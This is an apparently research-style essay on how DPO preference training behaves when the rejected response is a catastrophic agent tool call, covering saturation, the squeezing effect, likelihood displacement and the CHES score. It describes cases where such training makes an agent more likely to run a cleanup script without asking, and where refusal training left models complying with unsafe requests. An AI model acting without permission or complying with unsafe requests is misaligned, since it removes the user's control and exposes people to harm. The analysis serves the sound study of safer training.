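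Developers often run DPO for a single pass through the data, so each pair appears only once. For example, *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains on about 24,000 pairs in batches of 256, or about 95 updates. A pair can still saturate because similar pairs change the same parameters. In a dataset with a thousand recursive deletes on the rejected side, the early ones would lower the probability of the command's tokens in many contexts. Later pairs could then have large margins the first time the model trains on them, and add little to the training signal.

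Yan et al. and Cai et al. both use versions of Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If every pair in the dataset were saturated, Adam would scale up the small remaining gradients, and training would continue for longer than one would expect from the table. In a mixed dataset, the ordinary pairs keep that average high, so the saturated pairs have little influence.

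### Moderately and extremely improbable responses

Saturation might at least make very improbable responses harmless. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a paper on models that take both images and text. They call a rejected response easy if the model already gives it a low probability, and argue that moderately easy responses do more damage than extremely easy ones.

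Let $a = \sigma(\beta m)$, so that the gradient weight is $\beta(1-a)$. For an extremely easy response, they reason, the log-ratio goes to minus infinity, $a$ goes to 1 and the gradient disappears. For a moderately easy one, with a log-probability between −10 and −5, they put $a$ between 0.8 and 0.99, which leaves a weight between $0.01\beta$ and $0.2\beta$. Because the rejected response's own gradient is large and noisy, they think even this weight is enough to disturb the model, particularly through the squeezing effect.

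This reasoning confuses a low log-probability with a low log-ratio. The delete command is extremely easy by their definition, yet at the first update its $a$ is 0.5, more than twice the top of their range for moderately easy responses, and its weight is half of beta. With beta at 0.1, their range for $a$ corresponds to margins of about 14 to 46 nats. A response whose log-probability is now −10 cannot have fallen 14 nats, because it would have started with a probability above 1, so the rest of the margin would have to come from a rise in the chosen response's log-probability. With beta at 1, the margins are 1.4 to 4.6 nats, and their figures are consistent.

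The argument works better if "easy" refers to the margin. A pair can disturb the model as long as its weight is substantial, and every pair starts with a substantial weight. The delete command's pair still has to move through the full range from 0 to 46 nats, and the gradients of the command's rare tokens stay close to their maximum throughout. This gives no reason to think the command is safer than a moderately improbable response. Zhang, Cai and colleagues' main benchmark results compare complete training methods, so they cannot show which kind of response does more harm.

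The cleanup command with one wrong character in its path has a log-probability of −10, so an agent that faced a million such cleanups would issue the faulty command about 45 times. Lowering its log-probability by 20 nats would in practice eliminate those accidents. Lowering the recursive delete from −60 to −80 would prevent none, even though both changes could disturb the rest of the model by a similar amount.

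### Why the training curves look good

Developers usually monitor DPO through the training loss, the average margin and the reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs whose chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Pairs with catastrophic rejected responses can improve all three without changing what the agent does.

Reward accuracy is the easiest metric to satisfy because it only requires a margin above zero, and a few updates usually lower the probability of a delete command's rare tokens enough to produce one. Testing on held-out pairs does not solve this problem if their rejected responses are also commands the model would never issue, because a model that has learned to make recursive deletes less likely will also score well on new examples of them.

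*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) uses a stricter test, in which the model must give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. It sorts training pairs into four groups by whether the reference model and the trained model each rank them correctly, and tracks the loss of each group. The disk-space pair would stay in the group that both models rank correctly, however far its loss fell. Ranking accuracy therefore wouldn't count the lower loss as an improvement, but it couldn't show a real improvement on this pair either, because it is perfect from the start.

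An average margin can mislead because a few pairs may dominate it. Suppose 900 ordinary pairs have an average margin of 2 nats and 100 catastrophic pairs have an average margin of 50. The overall average is 6.8 nats, and nearly three quarters of it comes from pairs whose rejected command the agent would almost never have run.

Even on ordinary tasks, these measures predict performance poorly. When Yan and colleagues trained their larger model with rejected responses from Qwen, the margin averaged about 0.3 nats per token, but the share of mathematics answers that earned full marks stayed at 44.5%. When both responses came from the model itself, the margin was only about 0.001 nats per token, but the share rose to 47.5%. In another run, the training loss became very small in the second pass and the model distinguished chosen from rejected responses with 100% accuracy, which Yan and colleagues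 took as a sign of overfitting. With catastrophic commands, the same loss and accuracy curves could appear just because the task is easy.

*SimPO* (2024), which introduces a related loss with no reference model, also reports that raising the loss's target margin kept improving reward accuracy on held-out pairs, while the model's win rate against a baseline rose and then fell. A lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate either. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) plots the two for many possible policies in a synthetic setting, and some policies have both a lower loss and a lower win rate than others.

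Cai and colleagues tested these measures most directly. They kept the prompts, chosen responses and training procedure fixed and changed only the source of the rejected responses. For a 14-billion-parameter model, replacing rejected responses from a model of the same size with ones from a much smaller model raised coding accuracy from 59.7% to 63.3%. Neither the reward margins nor the changes in log-probability during training consistently showed which source would produce the better model.

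A developer can plot catastrophic pairs separately from ordinary ones, and plot the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses as well as the difference between their log-ratios. These curves would show whether the margin is growing because the chosen response is becoming more likely or because the log-probability of a delete command is falling from −60 nats to −110.

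## Where probability goes when an unlikely action is pushed down

Training that lowers the delete command's log-probability from −60 nats to −110 frees at most $10^{-26}$ of probability, but it can move far larger amounts between other outputs. A softmax divides the exponential of each token's logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so an update can make a token less likely by lowering its logit or by raising other logits, which increases the sum. Gradient descent does both, so it also changes the probabilities of outputs that appear in neither response of the pair. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced the squeezing effect, the shift of probability towards the most likely output, to this behaviour of the softmax.

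### How an update reaches other predictions

Ren and Sutherland start from a general question. After one small update on a training example with context $x_u$, how does the model's prediction in another context $x_o$ change? Their answer is a product of three terms, multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x_o)\; \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\; \mathcal{G}(x_u)$$

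$\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities in the training context and the example's target. For a target token $y$, it is the vector of current probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for $y$. $\mathcal{K}$ measures similarity by how much a parameter change that alters the logits in $x_u$ also alters them in $x_o$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, accounting for the fact that probabilities sum to one.

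A network that recognises handwritten digits illustrates the similarity term. Training it to answer "4" for an image of a four also raises the probability of "4" for some images of nines, because the two digits look alike. In a language model, the context includes the part of the response already written, so each token has its own context.

For DPO, the right-hand side contains one such product for each response, with opposite signs and the same gradient weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. Training shrinks the gap for a chosen token but not for a rejected one, so the rejected token's gradient stays large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to gaps that grow under downward pushes, especially in directions where the loss curves steeply.

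### A menu of four actions

Suppose an agent asked to free some disk space chooses one of four actions by generating a single token. It lists files with probability 0.70, asks the user with 0.25, moves files to the trash with 0.0499 and deletes them with 0.0001. These probabilities are illustrative, and "delete" is much more likely here than in the disk-space pair to keep the numbers readable.

A step of size 1 that pushes "delete" down changes the logit $z_j$ of each action $j$ by

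$$\Delta z_j = p_j - [\,j = \text{delete}\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 for "delete" and 0 for the other actions. The logit of "list files" rises by 0.70, that of "ask the user" by 0.25 and that of "move to trash" by 0.05, while the logit of "delete" falls by almost exactly 1. The step size combines the learning rate, the DPO gradient weight and the squared length of the model's internal feature vector. A single real update is usually much smaller.

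The table shows the result of this step, of a step that pushes "ask the user" up, and of both together.

| Action | Before | Push "delete" down | Push "ask the user" up | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List files | 0.70 | 0.791 | 0.376 | 0.490 |
| Ask the user | 0.25 | 0.180 | 0.573 | 0.475 |
| Move to trash | 0.0499 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
| Delete | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00011 | 0.00003 |

When training only pushes "delete" down, the probability of "list files" rises by 0.091. Of this, 0.070 comes from "ask the user", 0.020 from "move to trash" and less than a thousandth of the total from "delete". An action becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the logarithm of the softmax sum does, which here is 0.58. The logit for "ask the user" rises by less than that, so the action becomes less likely.

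Five steps lower the log-probability of "delete" by about 9 nats, raise the probability of "list files" to 0.99, and leave that of "ask the user" below 0.01.

In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) explains why the most likely action gains probability. The exponential function is steeper at larger values, so raising the top logit increases the softmax sum more than raising any other logit by the same amount. Raising the top logit is therefore the most efficient way to make "delete" less likely without changing the logit for "delete".

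### Which outputs gain and which lose

Ren and Sutherland prove two facts about such a step for a model with fixed features and one trainable output layer. The probability of the target falls, and the probability of the most likely other output rises. They add some trends that usually hold, and a first-order approximation shows where these come from. For a small step of size $s$ that pushes down token $y$, the log-probability of any other token $i$ changes by about

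$$\Delta \log p_i \approx s\,\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

So a token gains probability only if its current probability is above $\sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$. In the menu above, this threshold is about 0.55, and only "list files" exceeds it.

If all four actions had a probability of 0.25, the threshold would be zero and the other three actions would gain equally. As the distribution concentrates on one output, the threshold rises until only that output gains. Ren and Sutherland describe this as the rich getting richer and the poor getting poorer. A less likely target (smaller $p_y$) also raises the threshold, which worsens the squeezing for the outputs that lose.

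This last trend matters most for catastrophic tool calls, but it levels off quickly. If we lower the probability of "delete" from 0.0001 to $10^{-26}$ and give the difference to "move to trash", the results for the other three actions stay the same to three decimal places. The rare tokens of the delete command in the disk-space pair each have a probability of about 1 in 60,000, so making them even rarer would hardly increase the squeezing in their own contexts.

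Ren and Sutherland's summary also states that the most likely output gains more when the target is less likely. The menu is a counterexample. Pushing down "delete" raises "list files" to 0.791, while pushing down the more likely "ask the user" raises it to 0.892, because "ask the user" starts at 0.25 and has more probability to lose. Their appendix argues only that the other outputs fall more easily when the target is less likely. The menu is consistent with that, since "move to trash" falls to 0.029 when "delete" is pushed down and to 0.033 when "ask the user" is pushed down.

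They also tried the step on a small classifier with 50 classes and random features. When every class had a probability near 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution with high probabilities for classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most likely, moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about $10^{-5}$, raised class 11 sharply and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. Class 42 was about as improbable as a rare token in the delete command.

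Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, repeated the classifier experiment and also found squeezing for an unlikely target, but the largest change was only about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, probably because their distribution was already so concentrated that there was little probability left to move. Similarly, squeezing should have little noticeable effect inside a tool call where the model is almost certain of the next token, such as a closing bracket. It can have a much larger effect where several continuations are plausible, such as when an agent decides between acting and asking.

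The effect also occurs in reinforcement learning, where *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that pushing a sampled token down raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. *SPS* (2026) describes the resulting concentration of probability in models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each sampled response relative to others for the same prompt. These methods train on tokens sampled from the model, so they seldom push down a token as rare as those in a hand-written delete command.

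### The chosen response can cancel the squeezing

In DPO, the push on the rejected response always comes with an equally weighted push on the chosen one. If the chosen action is "ask the user" and both pushes act in the same context, the total change to each logit is

$$\big(p_j - [\,j = \text{delete}\,]\big) + \big([\,j = \text{ask}\,] - p_j\big) = [\,j = \text{ask}\,] - [\,j = \text{delete}\,]$$

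The $p_j$ terms, which caused the squeezing, cancel. The logit of "ask the user" rises by 1, that of "delete" falls by 1, and the other two don't change. The probability of the chosen action now rises from 0.25 to 0.475 (last column of the table). After five such steps it would be 0.98, whereas five steps on "delete" alone left it below 0.01.

The model with one score per response behaved the same way. In the menu example, pushing "ask the user" up without a rejected action raises its probability to 0.573, because that push also lowers the logit of "list files". Adding the push down on "delete" undoes that reduction, so "ask the user" gains less, but "delete" ends at 0.00003 instead of 0.00011. For an action that starts at $10^{-26}$, lowering the probability further would have no practical value in this context.

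Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation in an appendix and credit Razin and colleagues with observing it too, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts of the two responses are dissimilar. The cancellation also depends on the assumption that training can move each logit independently. In a real model, tokens with similar internal representations tend to move together, and Razin and colleagues base their account of likelihood displacement on this tendency.

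Squeezing in DPO therefore occurs only if the two responses influence the model unequally or appear in different contexts. Even then, it need not lower the chosen response's probability. If the chosen action on the menu were "list files", squeezing would raise its probability. So it is confusing that *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one phenomenon.

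### After the first differing token

In a real pair, the two responses share a context only up to the first token where they differ. Suppose both responses in the disk-space pair open with the same call to the command-line tool. The gradients from those shared tokens cancel. At the first difference, one response has a command that lists file sizes and the other has the delete command. Both commands follow the same context, so the softmax terms cancel there, as they do in the menu example.

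In the rejected response, the flags and the path of the data directory come after a delete command. The chosen response has no tokens in that context, so nothing offsets the downward push on the flags and path. Probability in that context concentrates on whichever flag or path was already most likely.

Saturation may come too late to prevent this. If a margin of 50 nats comes entirely from the fall in the delete command's log-probability, each of the command's five rare tokens has fallen by about 10 nats on average. In the menu example, 9 nats of unopposed pushing was enough to raise the top action's probability from 0.70 to 0.99.

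However, an agent almost never reaches these contexts. If three of the five rare tokens come before the path, the agent reaches the path with a probability of about $e^{-33}$, or $5 \times 10^{-15}$. Squeezing that was limited to these contexts would have no practical effect.

Squeezing can spread to other contexts because all contexts share the same parameters. According to Ren, the influence on another response depends on how severe the squeezing is in the training context, how similar the two contexts are and how probable the other response already is. The contexts most similar to the one where the model chooses a path for a recursive delete are probably those of legitimate deletions, such as the one after "remove the old build folder". There, making the data directory's path less likely would be useful, but making the most likely path even more likely would help only if that path was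 correct.

Ren tested whether squeezing still occurs when training uses pairs. He built a model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and fixed random features, and trained it on random sequences of equal length. When he only raised the probability of sequences, the predicted distributions became flatter, because each update raised a different token. When he also lowered the probability of other sequences with equal strength, the distributions became more peaked.

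His explanation is that each downward push shifts probability toward the token that is already most likely, so the pushes reinforce one another even when their targets differ. The experiment supports the claim that pairing alone does not remove squeezing. But its sequences were random, whereas a chosen and a rejected tool call usually share much of their formatting, which should allow more cancellation.

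The same reasoning extends to a whole dataset. Each chosen response is pushed up directly by its own pair and affected weakly by the rejected response in every other pair. Ren argues that these weak effects add up, and that they grow as training makes the rejected responses less likely. If so, a single pair with a catastrophic rejected response would have little effect on the rest of the model's behaviour, but thousands could have a much larger one. Researchers who probed models at the end of training dispute this extension from single updates to whole training runs.

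### Measurements on trained models

To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 random preference pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic-HH (dialogues with an assistant) and UltraFeedback (general instructions). They trained Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion). For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many responses besides the chosen and rejected ones, including rephrasings by ChatGPT, answers to other questions and shuffled words.

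During DPO, almost all the tracked text became less likely. The likelihood of the chosen responses typically rose at first and then fell, more slowly than that of the rejected ones. Each rejected response fell faster than its rephrasings, which fell faster than the rephrasings of the chosen response. Because even unrelated text became less likely, a drop in the likelihood of a rejected response's rephrasings is weak evidence that the model has learned to avoid the response's meaning. The difference between the two sets of rephrasings is better evidence that the preference spread beyond the exact wording.

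Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in a chosen response, and they call the result the greedy response. Its average log-probability rose steeply, from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses more slowly, from −130 to −90. For a 100-token response, a rise from −113 to −63 would mean that the top token's typical probability went from about 0.32 to 0.53.

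The name "greedy response" is a little misleading. As Ren points out, the model would not necessarily write this sequence, because it picks each token based on the preceding text of the chosen response, not on its own earlier picks. The sequence may not even be grammatical. The number measures how concentrated the predictions have become along the chosen text. Ren found a similar rise along random text, so the concentration was not limited to contexts from the preference pairs.

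Ren and Sutherland also varied how long the model had ordinary fine-tuning before DPO, with the same learning rate in both stages. Log-probabilities fell faster during DPO after ten passes of fine-tuning than after one. They take this as evidence that less likely targets worsen squeezing. But longer fine-tuning also makes the whole distribution more peaked, which would increase squeezing by itself, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

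The rejected responses in these datasets were also mostly reasonable answers that somebody liked less. Only the experiment with the small classifier tested a target with a probability as low as $10^{-5}$, and that experiment had no chosen response to counteract the downward push.

Mouiche and Bahi measured this independently while testing a modified loss. They ran ordinary DPO on Pythia-410M, making five passes over about 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs with a beta of 0.1. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 nats and that of the rejected responses fell by 26.35, while that of the greedy response rose by 5.85. Everything else they tracked fell by 24.76 nats, almost as much as the rejected responses. So most of the 14.45-nat margin between chosen and rejected responses came from a general decline in which the chosen responses fell less.

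These changes are in the same direction as Ren and Sutherland's results, but their size is uncertain. In an appendix, Mouiche and Bahi report that the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by only 4.84 nats under ordinary DPO, with the same model and training budget.

Other models behaved differently on the same dataset. With Qwen1.5-7B, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 6.24 nats and that of the rejected ones by 10.45. With LLaMA-7B, the drops were only 0.06 and 0.88, and on UltraFeedback its chosen responses rose by 1.13. The contrast between these two 7-billion-parameter models supports Mouiche and Bahi's conclusion that size alone does not determine how much a model squeezes.

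DPO barely changed LLaMA-7B, so these results don't show that it resists squeezing. Its margin on Anthropic-HH grew by 0.82 nats, and its average gradient weight fell by 3.7% during the part of training that Mouiche and Bahi analysed, compared with 43.5% for Pythia-410M. Training it until its margin matched Pythia's would be a fairer test. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and neither dataset is about tool calls.

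### What becomes more likely in an agent

The probabilities would shift in the same way whatever the actions were. Suppose the action at 0.70 were "run the cleanup script without asking", with the other probabilities unchanged. A downward push on "delete", unopposed in that context, would raise the script from 0.70 to 0.791 and lower asking the user from 0.25 to 0.180. Penalising a deletion the agent would almost never have made would therefore make it more likely to act without permission.

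This starting point is realistic, since the open-weight agents Plaut tested were also quick to act. Squeezing strengthens the most likely tool call whether or not it is safe, so an agent that usually asks first would become more likely to ask.

Pushing down an unlikely action can also make other rare mistakes rarer. On the original menu, one unopposed push on "delete" also lowers the log-probability of "move to trash" by 0.53 nats. If squeezing reached contexts where an agent writes file paths for routine cleanups, it would similarly lower the probability of a wrong character wherever the correct one was the most likely. A developer could get much the same benefit without training on disasters by lowering the sampling temperature, which concentrates the model's choices on likely tokens.

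The effect of squeezing also depends on how the developer runs the agent. An agent that always takes the most likely token will behave as before if the same tokens remain the most likely. If the agent samples instead, it will choose its usual tool call more often and the alternatives less often. For many agents, one of those alternatives is asking the user, so the share of runs in which the agent asks before acting is a more informative measurement here than the number of catastrophic calls, which was zero before training.

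## When the chosen response loses probability too

After DPO, an agent may ask first less often even when asking first is the chosen response. In many published runs, the chosen response's log-probability ends lower than it began.

Razin and colleagues apply the term likelihood displacement both to a single pair and to a whole training run, which they judge by the average log-probability of its chosen responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses the term for something more drastic, DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses to zero.

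When the chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite. "Catastrophic" describes the responses that gain probability, not the harm the rejected response would do. If an agent trained on the disk-space pair just words its question differently, the displacement is benign, even though the rejected tool call would do severe harm.

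### One prompt and two one-word answers

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the answer was a single token. They fine-tuned three small models on such answers, then ran 100 DPO updates on one prompt with one pair of tokens and a beta of 0.1. They repeated this with ten different prompts and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

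Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the drop was benign because the gains went to other spellings such as "yes". Training the same model to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained included "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

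The OLMo result is less alarming when broken down by training step. The drop from 0.85 to 0.01 is the largest between any two steps, not the change from start to finish. "Yes" gained 0.40 on average in the first five updates, and in half of the eight remaining runs "No" was also among the three tokens that gained most. By update 25, "no" and "No" with a space in front had gained 0.90 and 0.09, and "Yes" was no longer among the tokens that gained most. So most of the probability that "No" lost moved to other forms of the same word. The early rise of "Yes" could still matter, because developers often train on each pair only once and may stop at a comparable point.

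The outcome also depends on the starting model. Without the initial fine-tuning, OLMo's probability for "No" fell only from 0.98 to 0.85, and no token with the opposite meaning became noticeably more likely.

### How the preferred word can lose

A language model summarises the context in a vector called the hidden embedding, $h$. Each token $z$ has a vector called the unembedding, $W_z$, and the token's logit is the inner product of $h$ and $W_z$. Razin and colleagues treat both kinds of vector as freely trainable. If $h$ stayed fixed, the cancellation between the two pushes would keep the chosen token from losing probability.

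Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. The chosen token's log-probability then changes at a rate proportional to

$$(1-p_w)\lVert W_w\rVert^2 + p_l\lVert W_l\rVert^2 + (1-p_w+p_l)\lVert h\rVert^2 - (1-p_w+p_l)\langle W_w, W_l\rangle - \sum_{z \neq w,l} p_z\,\langle W_z,\, W_w - W_l\rangle$$

The first three terms are never negative, so they push the chosen token's probability up. The fourth term pushes it down if the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens point in similar directions. The last term covers every other token, weighted by its probability, and pushes the chosen token's probability down if the vectors of likely alternatives point in the direction of $W_w - W_l$.

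Each update moves the hidden embedding along that direction. Suppose, for illustration, that one direction in this space runs from refusal to assent, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 2, and ignore all other directions. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding by −1 − (−3) = 2 towards assent. This raises the logit of "Yes" by 4 and lowers the logits of "No" by 2 and "Never" by 6. The loss still falls, because the gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 4.

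The update also changes the unembeddings, which adds $\lVert h\rVert^2$ to the logit of "No". Even if "Never" starts with almost no probability, "No" loses probability to "Yes" whenever $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is below 6. Training against a rejected token with near-zero probability can therefore make the chosen token less likely. Both of the terms in the formula that can be negative remain when $p_l$ is zero.

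Razin and colleagues measured how much of $W_w - W_l$ lay along the chosen token's vector. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the difference had a length of 0.16 along the vector for "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. This split helps explain how unrelated or opposite words can gain probability, but it does not predict how much the chosen token loses. In OLMo-1B the two lengths were much closer, at 1.62 and 2.26, yet "No" lost far more probability than in Gemma-2B.

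### The CHES score

In a longer response, each token has its own hidden embedding, which the model computes from the context and the tokens before it. Let $S_w$ be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen response and $S_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the model represents the two responses similarly, and the second subtracts the chosen response's similarity to itself. A higher score should mean more displacement. Two identical responses score 0, although training on them would change nothing because their gradients cancel.

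The CHES score simplifies a longer formula that multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, so they set every coefficient to 1. This could be a poor approximation for tool calls. Each coefficient depends on how far the model's predictions are from the actual next tokens, so it is close to zero wherever the model is almost certain what comes next. The brackets and quotation marks of a tool call therefore have little effect on training, even though they count fully in the score.

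To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took subsets of 512 pairs around the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles and trained a separate model on each. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses' log-probability rose for the lowest-scoring pairs and fell more at higher percentiles. The results on AlpacaFarm were similar. Neither the edit distance between the two responses (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other) nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

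Response length complicates this result because a longer rejected response usually raises the CHES score. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. In one high-scoring pair about braiding hair, the chosen response had 268 tokens and the rejected one had 564. In a low-scoring pair about crab bisque, the chosen response had 508 tokens and the rejected one had 16. The experiment did not compare CHES with the difference in length alone, so it cannot show how much of CHES's success comes from similarity. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the evidence as suggesting that similar pairs might contribute more than others, and notes that researchers have measured similarity in different ways.

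A length-normalized version of the score replaces the two sums with averages. Razin and colleagues used this version to filter data in their experiment on refusals.

### Training a model to refuse made it comply

The experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every training prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the responses, and a refusal was always chosen over a response that complied. If both refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals.

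Training on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drops.

The table compares this run with three alternatives. The "gold" pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, both written by various other models and labelled by people. The filtered dataset contains the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores.

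| Training run | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma (nats) | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama (nats) | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| Original pairs with an added likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| Filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the added term |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

For catastrophic tool calls, the most important result is that the damaging pairs were on-policy and contained nearly identical responses, while the off-policy gold pairs, whose responses differed clearly, caused no displacement. A developer who replaces hand-written catastrophic calls with the model's own samples could therefore make displacement worse if the samples resemble each other.

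However, the gold run's pairs were off-policy as well as more contrasting, and its learning rate was five times lower than the original run's, because Razin and colleagues chose the highest rate at which training was stable. The filtered run is better evidence that contrast matters, since its pairs were on-policy, like the original run's, and it used the same learning rate. The score tended to be lower for pairs that contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. Refusal rates fell both when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals and when they trained only on pairs of two harmful answers.

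But filtering also shortened training. The original dataset had about 370 training pairs, so 5% is about 18, which fits into a single batch of 32, while one pass over the full dataset takes about a dozen batches. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from making fewer updates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again.

The filtered run also shows that the chosen response can lose log-probability without harm. The chosen refusals lost 45.7 nats in Gemma and 27.7 in Llama, yet both models refused more often. A refusal can be worded in many ways, so a model can become less likely to write one particular refusal and still refuse. The same applies to an agent that has many ways to ask a question.

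None of this tests a rejected response as unlikely as the delete command. Before training, the two models complied with about a fifth to a quarter of the unsafe prompts, so the rejected gold responses showed behaviour the models already produced.

### When two gradients point the same way

The squeezing effect depends on how improbable the rejected response is, while the CHES score measures how similar the two responses are. A result by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, shows how both can matter at once. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. After one small DPO update, the log-probabilities change by approximately

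$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times the gradient weight. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient *gradient entanglement*. The chosen response loses log-probability if the inner product exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. If the inner product exceeds the squared length of the rejected response's gradient instead, both responses gain. In every case the margin grows or stays the same.

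Dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives a simpler condition. The chosen response loses log-probability when

$$\cos(g_w, g_l) > \frac{\lVert g_w\rVert}{\lVert g_l\rVert}$$

The left-hand side measures how similar the two gradients are. The right-hand side depends partly on how improbable the responses are, because rare tokens have long gradients. With the logits as free parameters, the squared gradient lengths in the disk-space pair were about 2 for the chosen response and 10.7 for the delete command. With those values, the chosen response would lose log-probability if the cosine between the gradients exceeded 0.43. If both squared lengths were 2, the cosine would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. The delete command's rare tokens therefore lower the cosine needed for displacement, but displacement still happens only if the gradients are similar enough to exceed it.

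This resolves most of the apparent conflict between the two accounts. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion through a separate derivation, in which the effect of a DPO update depends on both the initial probabilities and the geometry of the model's outputs.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured these gradients for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, but the chosen response would lose log-probability only if the inner product also exceeded the squared length of the chosen response's gradient. For about 18% of pairs, it exceeded the squared length of the rejected response's gradient, so a first update on the pair would have raised the log-probability of both responses. Such a joint rise is less likely when the rejected response is a delete command full of rare tokens, because its gradient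 is long.

Shared wording after the first difference can make the gradients more similar. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ in one token in the middle, and assume that the shared tokens after it are more likely following the chosen token than the rejected one. Then the chosen response gains log-probability at the token that differs and loses some at every shared token after it, so a longer shared ending causes a larger drop.

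Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely. When both responses continued with "sentiment", the chosen one became less likely, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The experiment supports the prediction about shared endings, but the inequality did not hold in the two cases where the chosen response lost probability. They suggest that their approximation for small updates was too loose, so the inequality is better for understanding the mechanism than for predicting an individual run.

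### Two versions of the disk-space pair

In one version of the disk-space pair, the chosen response deletes a cache folder and the rejected one uses the same command to delete the data directory. In the other, the chosen response is a clarifying question and the rejected one is the delete command. The predictions below are inferences from the two accounts, since none of the experiments above used tool calls.

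The squeezing account predicts little squeezing for the version with two paths, because the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one act in identical or similar contexts and largely cancel. It predicts more for the version with a question, because the command's flags and path have no counterpart in the chosen response. If the effect spreads to the context where the agent decides whether to ask, the question loses probability when acting was already more likely than asking.

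The similarity account predicts the opposite ranking, with the chosen deletion more at risk of losing probability than the chosen question. The CHES score can be written as $\langle S_w, S_l - S_w\rangle$. When the two responses differ only in their paths, the embeddings before the path cancel in $S_l - S_w$, so the score should be close to 0. That is high compared with the negative score expected for a question and a command of equal length. But a developer should calculate the score instead of judging by the wording, because edit distance did not predict displacement in the experiments.

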